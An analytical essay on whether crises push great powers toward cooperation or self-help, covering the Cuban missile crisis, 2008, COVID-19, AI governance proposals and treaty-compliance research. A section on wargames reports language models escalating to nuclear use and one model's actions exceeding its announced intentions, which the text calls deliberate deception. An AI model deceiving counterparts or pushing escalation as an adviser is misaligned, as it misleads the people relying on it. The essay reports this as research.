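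No institution backed the trade, which rested on a spoken promise. When the Soviet ambassador brought a letter setting out the terms, Robert Kennedy gave it back. Washington still kept the promise. It gave up little by doing so, because the Jupiters were obsolete and submarines could replace them. The Soviet Union could also have embarrassed the president by publishing the deal. Realists can easily explain a bargain of this kind.

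Secrecy also affected what people learned from the crisis. Most Americans believed that Khrushchev had backed down because Kennedy stood firm. Kennedy even kept the trade from Vice-President Lyndon Johnson, who succeeded him a year later. If governments tend to repeat whatever they think worked last time, as Leng found, then leaders who don't know about a concession may be too tough in the next crisis.

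### What the crisis added to the agreements of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis, the last part of Khrushchev's first offer took almost twelve hours to reach Washington through the American embassy in Moscow. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, known as the hotline. In August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

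People had already proposed a hotline before the crisis, and talks on a test ban had begun in 1958. In August 1962, two months before the blockade, the United States and Britain offered a treaty that would have left underground tests legal. The Soviet Union rejected it but accepted a very similar treaty eleven months later. This is close to a before-and-after comparison of the same states on the same issue, and it supports the view that the crisis made agreement easier.

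The Soviet Union had also completed a large series of tests by the end of 1962. It was falling out with China, which was building its own bomb and opposed the treaty. Talks between the Soviet and Chinese parties broke down in Moscow in July 1963, while the test ban negotiators were meeting there. Khrushchev may have wanted an agreement with Washington partly because he was losing his main ally.

The crisis did not change attitudes to inspection. A ban on all tests would have required visits to sites where instruments had detected suspicious tremors. The Americans wanted seven visits a year, but the Soviets, who feared spying, would allow only three. The negotiators therefore settled for a treaty that each side could check from outside the other's territory. The treaty protected people from fallout but did little to slow the arms race, because underground testing continued for decades.

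The hotline had its first serious use in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and Washington sent aircraft from a carrier to help it. President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow where the aircraft were going and why, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an attack on Egypt. The earlier example of Arvia's hotline was meant to test this kind of behaviour, in which a state discloses its military movements to a rival.

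During the 1962 Cuban crisis, Washington sent Moscow a notice explaining the signals its navy would use to make submarines surface, but Soviet submarine commanders later said they never received it. The Americans were therefore willing to share such information before the hotline existed. The hotline made the warning faster and more likely to reach someone who could act on it, which is the modest effect institutionalists predict.

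### A crisis that brought no agreement

In August 1958 Chinese artillery began shelling Quemoy, an island a few kilometres from the mainland held by the rival Chinese government on Taiwan. The United States sent aircraft carriers and escorted supply ships most of the way to the island. American commanders had plans for nuclear strikes on Chinese airfields, but President Eisenhower insisted that any fighting should start with conventional weapons. In October China announced that it would shell the island only on odd-numbered days, and it kept to some form of this schedule until the end of 1978.

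An earlier crisis over the same islands, in 1954–55, led to regular talks between American and Chinese ambassadors and a small agreement on letting each other's civilians go home. During that first crisis, China also decided to build a nuclear bomb. After the second crisis, the ambassadors kept meeting, but the two governments signed no agreement to make a third crisis less dangerous.

Several differences from Cuba could explain this. The United States did not recognise the government in Beijing, which made any treaty awkward. China could not yet strike American territory, so the two sides did not face the same danger. Washington and Moscow had also been arguing over drafts of a test ban for four years before Cuba. There was no such draft for the dispute over Taiwan, and neither side would give up its position on who ruled the island. Two cases are too few to tell which difference mattered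 most.

### The crash of 2008 and the pandemic of 2020

Non-military emergencies show whether danger alone makes governments look after only themselves. In autumn 2008, after the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, banks around the world stopped lending to one another. Six Western central banks cut interest rates together in October, and China cut its own the same day. In November the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, Russia and the United States, held their first summit. Governments later agreed on the Basel III rules, which require banks to hold more capital, and set up the Financial Stability Board to watch for new risks.

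States had opportunities to exploit the emergency. Henry Paulson, then the American treasury secretary, later wrote that Russian officials had suggested to China that both countries sell their bonds in America's big mortgage companies, which would have forced Washington into an expensive rescue. Russia denied this. By Paulson's account China refused, which would have made sense because dumping the bonds would have reduced the value of its own holdings.

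Cooperation had limits even during the 2008 financial crisis. The G20 leaders promised not to raise new trade barriers, but within a few months 17 of the 20 members had done so, by the World Bank's count. The US Federal Reserve lent dollars to fourteen foreign central banks, but not to China's or Russia's. Still, the new barriers were small compared with those of the 1930s, and governments that competed in other ways helped keep the world's banks open.

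In the pandemic, by contrast, many states made a clear move towards self-help. By April 2020, according to the World Trade Organization, 80 countries and customs territories had restricted exports of medical goods such as masks and ventilators, most of which had crossed borders freely a few months earlier. Germany briefly stopped shipments even to its partners in the European Union, and the American government pressed the manufacturer 3M to stop sending masks to Canada. By the end of the year, high-income countries, with about 14 per cent of the world's people, had reserved about half of the vaccine doses on order.

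Most export bans applied to friends and rivals alike. A government that keeps masks for its own hospitals is putting its citizens first, but it may not want other countries to suffer. Self-help of this kind differs from zero-sum conduct, and it can end as soon as supplies recover. The United States and China went beyond self-help. Each blamed the other for the outbreak, and in July 2020 Washington gave notice that it would leave the World Health Organization (WHO), which it accused of favouring China.

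### Whether binding AI rules need an emergency

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a March report from the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) use cases like these to argue that a major emergency could make governments more willing to agree on rules for artificial intelligence. They think binding international rules are close to impossible at present. The United States sees no reason to restrict its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to the inner workings of its models. An emergency, such as AI failures that freeze financial markets or an AI system that escapes human control, could make doing nothing worse than agreeing. It would also shorten deadlines and weaken the officials and companies that normally block new rules.

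Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare before a disaster by drafting treaties, agreeing on which uses of AI are unacceptable, and setting up private channels between officials and experts. Sensible proposals would then be ready when the opportunity comes. The test ban supports this advice, since negotiators in 1963 could take up a text both sides already knew.

Chatham House bases its report's advice on three earlier emergencies. It argues that the response to the 2008 crash worked because four conditions held at once: all the major economies suffered, experts understood the cause, institutions already existed, and a few officials had the authority to act quickly. It acknowledges the drawback that poorer countries had little say in the rules that followed.

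The second case is WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded payment. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day. It disrupted over a third of the regional organisations in England's health service before a researcher stopped it by registering a web address. Britain reorganised its cyber defences afterwards, but little international reform followed because no institution had the authority to lead it, though Chatham House credits the attack with clarifying that hospitals should be off limits. The attack also involved a great power, since the program spread using a tool that America's National Security Agency had kept secret until someone leaked it. No treaty followed to stop governments from keeping such tools.

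COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, and estimates of total excess deaths run from about 19 to 36 million. Yet governments disputed the origin of the virus, distrusted experts and blamed one another, and the WHO could not enforce anything. Chatham House finds little durable international reform, and notes that important parts of the recent Pandemic Agreement are not binding. The lesson for AI is that an emergency is more likely to produce rules if it hits every major power and the field already has respected institutions than if each government can blame another.

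One objection is that such lists favour emergencies that led to reform. The report's other main example is the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, after which states agreed within five months on a duty to notify others of accidents. People remember Chernobyl partly because of what followed. Chatham House handles this problem better than many authors, since it includes COVID-19 and says that not every crisis brings change. But its broader claim is that lasting rules rarely come from foresight alone, and testing that requires studying periods without emergencies as well.

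Examples of great powers writing binding rules after emergencies cannot show whether emergencies make such rules more likely unless they are compared with quiet periods. Suppose great powers had written binding rules after 8 of 40 emergencies. If they had also done so in 8 of 40 comparable quiet periods, emergencies would have made no difference, but if they had done so in only 2, emergencies would have quadrupled the rate. States also sometimes write rules before an emergency occurs. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited nuclear weapons in orbit before any state had stationed one there.

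Chatham House's four conditions are also too many to test on three cases. The 2008 crash met all of them and COVID-19 met hardly any, so nobody can tell from these two which condition was responsible for the outcome. The Cuban missile crisis, which is not among the case studies, fits the conditions fairly well. Both sides faced destruction, the cause was plain, two leaders could decide, and talks on a test ban were already under way. The crisis over Quemoy lacked the shared danger and the prepared agreement. These comparisons give the conditions some support, though loose conditions are easy to fit to cases whose outcomes are already known.

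### The Iran war of 2026

The war in Iran is a current but limited test. Attacks repeatedly shut the Strait of Hormuz, the passage through which tankers leave the Persian Gulf. In 2024 about a fifth of the oil consumed worldwide went through it, mostly to Asia. The closures were therefore likely to hurt China more directly than the United States, which exports more oil and fuel than it imports. American drivers also pay more, however, when world prices rise.

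When President Trump met China's leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that the two countries had a shared interest in having oil shipped through the strait, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). A government that cared mainly about relative gains might have been content to see its rival lose more. But the remark committed neither government to anything. In Keohane's terms, cooperation would require at least one of them to adjust its policy. For example, China could put pressure on Iran despite some harm to its own interests, or the American navy could protect tankers bound for Chinese ports. Either act would be much better evidence than a statement to reporters.

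The war did not stop Trump and Xi from holding their third substantial meeting of 2026, and Xi described relations as "generally stable and improved". The same day, the two held talks with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, which produced modest agreements but no major breakthrough. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces had expired in February, but that date had been fixed since 2021, so the war cannot explain the timing.

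Continued meetings are weak evidence against a return to realist behaviour, because the war was not clearly a crisis between the great powers. It was one only if leaders of at least two of the three powers feared fighting each other. If they did not, the closing of the strait was more like the 2008 financial crash than the Cuban missile crisis, though the harm fell less evenly than in 2008.

The three governments did agree about an institution, though not one for shipping. Their joint statement said that state officials should have immunity from the International Criminal Court, which is seeking Putin's arrest and which the Trump administration has sanctioned. None of the three countries is a member of the court, so they gave up little by making the statement. The rivals agreed on a position meant to weaken an institution that other states had built. This would count as cooperation if the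 measure is deals, but as realist conduct if the measure is institutions.

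## What simulated crises show

Crises between great powers are too few and too different to show which conditions make governments more aggressive. Vasquez and Owsiak's fifteen cases span almost two centuries, and there has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. Researchers therefore use wargames, in which players decide for each side and rules or umpires determine the results. Unlike real crises, games can be repeated with one condition changed, such as a deadline or the rival's strength.

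The players in simulated crises have traditionally been officials and experts. Panda and Reddie (2026) explain in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that researchers study how these people reason as well as what they decide. In recent years, language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have replaced some of the human players.

### Three language models in a nuclear crisis

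In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, which reports an unusually detailed experiment of this kind. Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has better technology and far more nuclear warheads, and the other has a much larger army.

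In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention, and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 options. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the numbers Payne used for scoring.

| Group | Options | Range | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concessions | 8 | Complete surrender to symbolic restraint | −95 to −5 |
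| Return to pre-crisis positions | 1 | | 0 |
| Pressure and conventional war | 11 | Formal protests to all-out conventional war | 3 to 100 |
| Nuclear threshold | 5 | Nuclear signalling to a single tactical strike | 125 to 450 |
| Nuclear campaign | 4 | Attack on a homeland base to a last warning | 575 to 950 |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | Attack on the capital and population centres | 1000 |

After each turn, the side that chose the higher option gained territory, roughly in proportion to the gap between the two choices. A side won when it led by 5 points. Nuclear actions also carried a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that raised them one to three rungs.

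Tactical nuclear strikes, which hit military targets, occurred in 95 per cent of the games, and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. Full nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its lesser nuclear actions. No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action taken was a return to pre-crisis positions, which the models chose 45 times, in about 7 per cent of their decisions. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear actions, including threats.

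GPT-5.2's actions roughly matched its announcements 75 per cent of the time, Claude's 72 per cent and Gemini's 50 per cent. When GPT-5.2's actions didn't match, it more often did less than it had announced than more. Claude's record looks more like deliberate deception. Its low-level actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, which built trust, but 70 per cent of its mid-level actions went further than it had announced.

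The scoring helps to explain why nobody conceded, since a concession always lost ground to a rival who stood firm. Because the game was zero-sum, it could not test whether the models would have passed up a deal that benefited both sides. The games also began in the middle of a crisis, with no earlier, calmer period for comparison, so they cannot show whether hard bargaining was a return to realist behaviour.

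The rules did not force the models to escalate. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats in a game that lasted 16 turns.

### What the power shift and the deadlines changed

In some scenarios, Payne told the model playing a rising power that this was its moment to challenge the established order, and the model playing a declining power that backing down would set off challenges around the world. In all of these games, the models wrote about acting before an opportunity closed, which Payne counts as support for power transition theory. But when Claude explained why it was pressing its advantage, it cited an instruction that the opportunity might not come again, so at least some of this reasoning repeated the briefing.

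The power shift also existed only in the briefing. Under Payne's rules, forces can shrink in combat, but the rising state has no way to grow. In Fearon's and Powell's models, a declining state attacks because its rival will be able to demand more later, and nothing in Payne's rules made that true. Payne also did not run the same game without the language of rise and decline, so the effect of that language is unknown. The nearest comparison is with the alliance scenario, where GPT-5.2's peaks on the ladder ranged from 125 to 250, compared with 175 to 450 in the power-transition games, but there were only two alliance games and three power-transition games.

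The experiment provides better evidence about deadlines. Nine games had only the general limit of 40 turns, while twelve had a deadline between turns 12 and 20. If neither side had won outright by the deadline, the side with more territory won. The wins below exclude games in which a model played against itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without | Average action with |
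|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |

Only GPT-5.2 changed much when games had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, which brought it up to the other two models' level. A change this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few games.

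However, as Payne acknowledges, the scenarios with deadlines also described more frightening situations. In one, the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated faced annihilation. In another, defeat meant prison or execution for the leaders. A race for minerals had a deadline and a winner-takes-all prize but no threat to the state's survival. In that scenario, GPT-5.2 peaked at between 450 and 725, at least as high as it ever went without a deadline but mostly lower than in the other deadline games. Time pressure and high stakes may both have mattered, though GPT-5.2 played only two games in each of these scenarios.

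Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, saw much less escalation in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026). Their AI players set their own aims and wrote their own moves instead of picking from a list. Two nuclear powers with an old border dispute carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Nuclear weapons were used only when one side was given an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms.

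League and Dawson's games suggest that a stated goal may drive escalation more than a change in relative strength does. They ran only a few games of each kind, though, and the change in strength was small, just a few extra weapons. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying whether the players choose their own goals and whether they pick moves from a list.

### Human experts in the same crisis

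To compare models with people, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave both the same crisis. The 214 human players had experience in government, the military, intelligence or academic research, and worked in 48 teams. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated similar teams. Each team advised an American president while a carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. By the second move, an American AI-enabled weapon had misfired and caused casualties among the militia.

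Lamparth and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between GPT-3.5 and the teams of human experts in how often they chose 16 of the 21 possible actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, this is a lenient test of similarity. Where the models did differ from the experts, they were not always more aggressive. All three were more inclined to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon select targets.

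The models were poor at imitating different kinds of people. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices, and their discussions were implausibly harmonious. The human experts' choices are more relevant to how states behave. They depended on whether China wanted to escalate or to keep the status quo, while the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training had no detectable effect. So these experts did not treat every rival alike, although the briefing told them China's aims, which a real government would have to guess.

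In another 2024 study, summarised in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), AI models ran eight nations for a simulated fortnight. All five models were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes including nuclear attack. The 2025 paper showed that simple changes in how users set up the models could greatly reduce escalation in the same game. Both early studies used models that are now obsolete, but later work by Payne and by League and Dawson found the same sensitivity to set-up.

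### Playing out an AI race

In other exercises, players compete to build advanced AI. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an early version of the game now called Intelligence Rising. Its eight roles included the chief executives and heads of AI research at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and the Chinese company Tencent. The game used a "world chaos" score to track wider damage from the race. Facilitators who later oversaw 43 games in four years saw players repeatedly reach international agreements but struggle to make them last. They also found that unexpected crises could change the course of a game. These observations come from varied sessions, so they can't be used to estimate how often players cooperate.

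The attitudes written into the roles may largely decide the outcome. In one session of another tabletop game, a competent American government that was very worried about AI led an agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In a second session, China had that role but less leverage over the other players, no pause held, and the AI systems won. This is one player's account of two sessions, and the AI systems' goals were partly random, but a facilitator who makes one government want a pause also makes a pause much more likely.

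The American research organisation RAND has run many shorter exercises. Girven, who works there, counts 52 runs of nine crisis scenarios about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The two-hour sessions totalled more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a session. A simulated national security adviser leads the players through each crisis (Predd, Chessen and Smith, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). In four runs of a scenario about a robot insurgency, the players played a committee of senior American officials (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). Because no team plays the Chinese government, this format can show what Americans might propose but not how often rivals cooperate.

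In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had about 340 people play a laboratory game in pairs, as developers in a race. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Unsafe earned more points and moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1. The leader at the end won a prize of 100 points, which the players split if they tied. But a winner could lose everything, and the probability of this rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

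The average race lasts nine rounds. If both players always choose Safe, each ends with 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe once against an opponent who always chooses Safe takes the whole prize and can expect about 99 points, even under the 90 per cent rule. If both always choose Unsafe under that rule, each can expect about 7 points.

Players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in the first five rounds. They behaved almost identically under the 60 and 90 per cent rules, although the experimenters had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make them more careful. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In analyses they had not planned in advance, Fernández Domingos and Han found that an opponent's Unsafe move nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round.

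The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe, but this link was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated link was slightly negative.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven recent language models. The models' rates of Unsafe play ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and Claude Opus 5's rate was 33 per cent. When Pham and colleagues sorted all the players into eleven patterns of play, they found people in every pattern, but all of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two. A researcher who used only one model to represent a government could therefore conclude that AI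 races are mostly safe or mostly reckless, depending on the model.

Pham and colleagues also tested whether a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. The larger models may have done better, but plausible moves do not by themselves show that a player has weighed the risks.

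### What carries over to governments

Human players use real judgement in a game, but because they know that nobody will die, they may take risks that would terrify them in office. League and Dawson add that games push players to act, while real governments can often wait. Both problems could make simulated crises more violent than real ones. These problems matter less when researchers compare two versions of the same game, because the players are equally safe in both. However, fear might also change how people respond to a deadline or a stronger rival.

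The text that language models learn from creates a further problem. Panda and Reddie point out that the published literature on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve at length but has much less on ending a war or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and express their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record may therefore overestimate how readily leaders would strike. That record also includes realist theory. If a model trained on Organski and Mearsheimer behaves as they predict, this is hardly independent evidence that they are right about states. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, accepts that such games recover patterns in the training text rather than real political psychology.

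Running more games does not remove a bias that every copy of a model shares. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the state of the simulated world, and more runs would only have measured that bias more precisely.

These flaws matter less if the question is how an AI adviser might behave, because the adviser would have learned from the same texts. Payne's results are direct evidence about three models, which newer ones have since replaced. They show that a government could find a model restrained in open-ended tests and then get very different advice from it as a deadline approached. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* adds that officials who rely on a single family of models would get the same bias from every adviser. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that the proper use of open-ended wargames today is to stress-test such advisers, and that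 no game using language models should inform policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit.

Advice affects a state's conduct only if leaders follow it. According to Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Payne's models did not have to persuade a human leader, and no leader could overrule them. To find out whether AI advice makes governments more aggressive, researchers would need to put human teams in the same crisis, give only some of them an AI adviser, and compare their decisions.

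## Whether institutions change what powerful states do

Washington kept its unwritten promise to Moscow after the Cuban crisis, but in 2020 it gave notice that it would leave the World Health Organization, which was established by treaty. Both cases raise the question of whether rules and organisations change what a powerful state would do for its own reasons. Realists and institutionalists argued about this most directly in the mid-1990s, when Western governments hoped that NATO, the European Community and the United Nations (UN) would keep the peace after the Cold War.

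### Mearsheimer's argument and the reply

Mearsheimer (1994) concludes in *The False Promise of International Institutions* that institutions have "minimal influence on state behavior". He starts from a premise his opponents share, that states are selfish and operate under anarchy, and argues that the strongest states write the rules to keep or enlarge their share of power. Institutions therefore mirror the balance of power and have to change when it does. On this view, the balance between the two superpowers kept the peace in Cold War Europe, and NATO was a tool Washington used to manage its side of that balance.

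Keohane and Martin agree that power and interests shape institutions, but they ask why governments would put so much money and prestige into institutions that made no difference. Mearsheimer answers that American policymakers dislike realism and prefer a more hopeful theory. Keohane and Martin find it odd that a realist, who assumes states are rational, would explain state behaviour by a collective delusion. In a separate reply, John Ruggie recalls that American officials had institutional aims when they backed the UN, NATO and European unification after 1945, and that realists consistently opposed them. So governments believed that institutions were useful, though they could have been wrong.

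Mearsheimer also repeats Grieco's objection that institutionalists overlook relative gains. He cites Michael Mastanduno's study of American policy towards Japan on fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television, which found that relative gains mattered and cheating did not, even between allies. Keohane and Martin concede that early institutionalists neglected the division of gains. But they think uneven gains can make institutions more useful, because states that prefer different deals need help settling on one. An institution can also record who is gaining, so that partners can even out the gains over time. A weakness of this reply is that a state could learn from the same records about a gap it had not noticed.

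Mearsheimer thinks institutionalism hardly applies to military affairs, because a state that loses a war may get no chance to retaliate against the state that cheated it. Keohane and Martin answer that their argument about information applies to security as well as to trade.

Mearsheimer looks for cases in which states would have been too afraid of cheating to cooperate without an institution, and he finds hardly any. One disputed case is the Falklands War of 1982, when Britain persuaded its European Community partners to keep up sanctions against Argentina by making concessions on the Community's budget and farm policy. Mearsheimer thinks Britain could have struck these bargains without the Community. Keohane and Martin reply that outside the Community, Britain got significant support only from the Commonwealth and the United States, and that American support came after the fighting had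 begun. This comparison somewhat favours Keohane and Martin, but the Community's members were also Britain's neighbours and close trading partners, and none was a rival great power.

### Four ways a rule might bind a strong state

Keohane and Martin stress information more than any other mechanism. A strong state needs to know what its rivals are doing as much as a weak one does, so it has a selfish reason to keep an institution that provides this information. But it also has more ways than a weak state to find out for itself, such as satellites and spies.

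A state that breaks a rule can damage its reputation and lose future deals, but this risk restrains it less the more other states need it. Suppose a state can gain 3 units by breaking a rule, but its partners then deal with it less, so it loses 1 unit in every later period. If it values a unit next period at 0.9 of a unit now, the total loss is worth 9 units now, so it keeps the rule. But if its partners depend on its market or army, they may cut back so little that it loses only 0.2 units a period. The total loss is then worth 1.8 units, so it gains more than it loses by breaking the rule.

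Linking issues gives a state more to lose by breaking a rule, because it ties compliance to something else the state wants, as Britain tied sanctions to the European Community's budget. Great powers usually have more favours to offer or withhold, so they are more likely to use such links than to be constrained by them.

Rules can also win supporters inside a country. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an article from the think tank CSIS, gives the example of nuclear power companies, which may press their government to comply so that nobody disrupts their business. Terrence Chapman and Dan Reiter (2004) found a similar effect in a great power, the United States. The usual rise in a president's approval after using force was up to 9 percentage points larger when the UN Security Council supported the action. This mechanism can work even when other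 states are too weak to punish violations, as long as the government fears its voters, companies or courts. It may stop working when a new government relies on different supporters.

### Why good compliance proves little

States keep most of the treaties they sign, with little enforcement. Some scholars, among them Abram and Antonia Chayes, inferred that states rarely break rules deliberately, and that better advice and clearer texts would improve compliance more than punishment would. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, objected that states choose which treaties to write, and can keep compliance high by choosing easy ones. They compare this with a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces. High compliance therefore does not show that enforcement is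 useless.

The invented figures below, for two treaties, show how misleading a compliance rate can be. One treaty caps tariffs at 30 per cent, which nearly all its members would have stayed under anyway, and the other caps them at 5 per cent.

| Group of states | Number | Keep tariffs under the cap | Would do so without the treaty | Effect of the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the 30 per cent treaty | 100 | 95 | 95 | None |
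| States outside the 30 per cent treaty | 50 | 10 | 10 | None |
| Members of the 5 per cent treaty | 100 | 60 | 10 | 50 more states |

The easy treaty has 95 per cent compliance and no effect. Comparing members with non-members misleadingly suggests a large effect, since 95 per cent of members and 20 per cent of non-members stay under the cap. Many members violate the demanding treaty, but it changes what half of them do.

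Downs and colleagues call the difference between the two treaties depth, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two states would charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. As they agree on deeper cuts, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. A 5 per cent cut holds if each side would answer cheating with two periods of high tariffs. A cut of about 37 per cent holds only if the punishment lasts for ever, and no threat of punishment can sustain a deeper cut. The exact numbers depend on the model, but the reasoning implies that great powers, which are hard to punish, will mostly sign shallow treaties with each other. The exceptions, which may include some arms treaties, should be deals that each side would keep because it fears what would follow if they collapsed.

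### What a currency rule did

The best-known attempt to separate a treaty's effect from its members' prior intentions concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) founding treaty. A state that accepts the article promises not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that accepting it made a state up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions. She thought governments accepted it to reassure markets, and breaking the promise would damage their reputation.

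von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed her data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. States that had signed restricted payments in 26 per cent of the yearly observations, and the others did so in 76 per cent. But the change came too early. About four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent. The IMF usually urged governments to sign only after they had lifted their restrictions, and states that would eventually sign had been less restrictive than the rest long beforehand. Von Stein then built a model that allowed for unmeasured motives, such as a new leader's conversion to free markets, and concluded that the promise itself had little constraining power.

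Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. Even if only governments that mean to comply sign it, the treaty can still hold them to their promise when they are later tempted to break it. A government may even lift restrictions early because it intends to sign, which would also be an effect of the treaty. They also found a technical flaw that made von Stein's estimates unreliable. Most of the drop from 27 points to von Stein's 13 came from other changes, such as a different way of allowing for time since the last restriction.

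They then used matching, which pairs each signatory with a similar state that did not sign. For 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories, they found a partner with the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and a similar economy and trade policy. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely than their partners to restrict payments. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 4 to 43 points, so the effect probably exists but could be small. Matching also cannot remove differences that nobody measured.

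A later study by Joseph Grieco, Christopher Gelpi and T. Camber Warren (2009) found that the effect of signing depends on whether a government has since shifted to the left or the right. The same promise can therefore bind one government but not its successor. This also matters for great powers, although the study concerns importers' access to foreign currency, which has little to do with great-power rivalry.

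### Ceasefires, the bomb and the UN

Virginia Page Fortna's *Peace Time* (2004) examines how long 48 ceasefires lasted in wars between states after 1945, allowing for how costly and decisive each war had been and how often the two sides had fought before. Peace lasted longer where the agreement created demilitarised zones, peacekeeping missions or joint commissions to settle incidents. States did not use these measures only where peace was already likely to last, so selection is less likely to explain the result. However, Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen (2005) reanalysed the data and found that the terms of the agreement mattered little after accounting for how the war had gone and whether outsiders had pressed the two sides to stop.

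Most of these wars involved minor powers. Korea is an exception. The 1953 armistice there ended fighting between American and Chinese troops and set up a demilitarised zone four kilometres wide. Neither side has restarted the war. The zone has probably prevented some accidents, but American troops in the South and Chinese support for the North would have discouraged an attack even without it.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons and requires them to accept inspections. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six of thirteen earlier statistical studies found less proliferation among members, while seven found mixed results or no significant link. The studies could not be used to distinguish between three kinds of member: states that joined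 because they did not want the bomb, states that wanted it and gave up under pressure, and states whose new leaders wanted it but feared that expelling inspectors would expose them.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) tried to separate the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty from the reasons states join it. They estimated how likely each state was to join in each year, then compared members with non-members that had similar estimates. The yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members. An unmeasured difference between the two groups would have to be quite large to reverse this finding. One could exist, because governments that want a bomb take care to hide it, but this is the best statistical evidence that a security treaty has changed what states do.

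This effect is weak evidence about whether the treaty binds great powers, though. The NPT lets the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted it together during the Cold War, and it mostly restrains other states. A realist can therefore accept the whole effect and explain it as two rivals protecting their shared advantage, although they had to cooperate for decades to do so.

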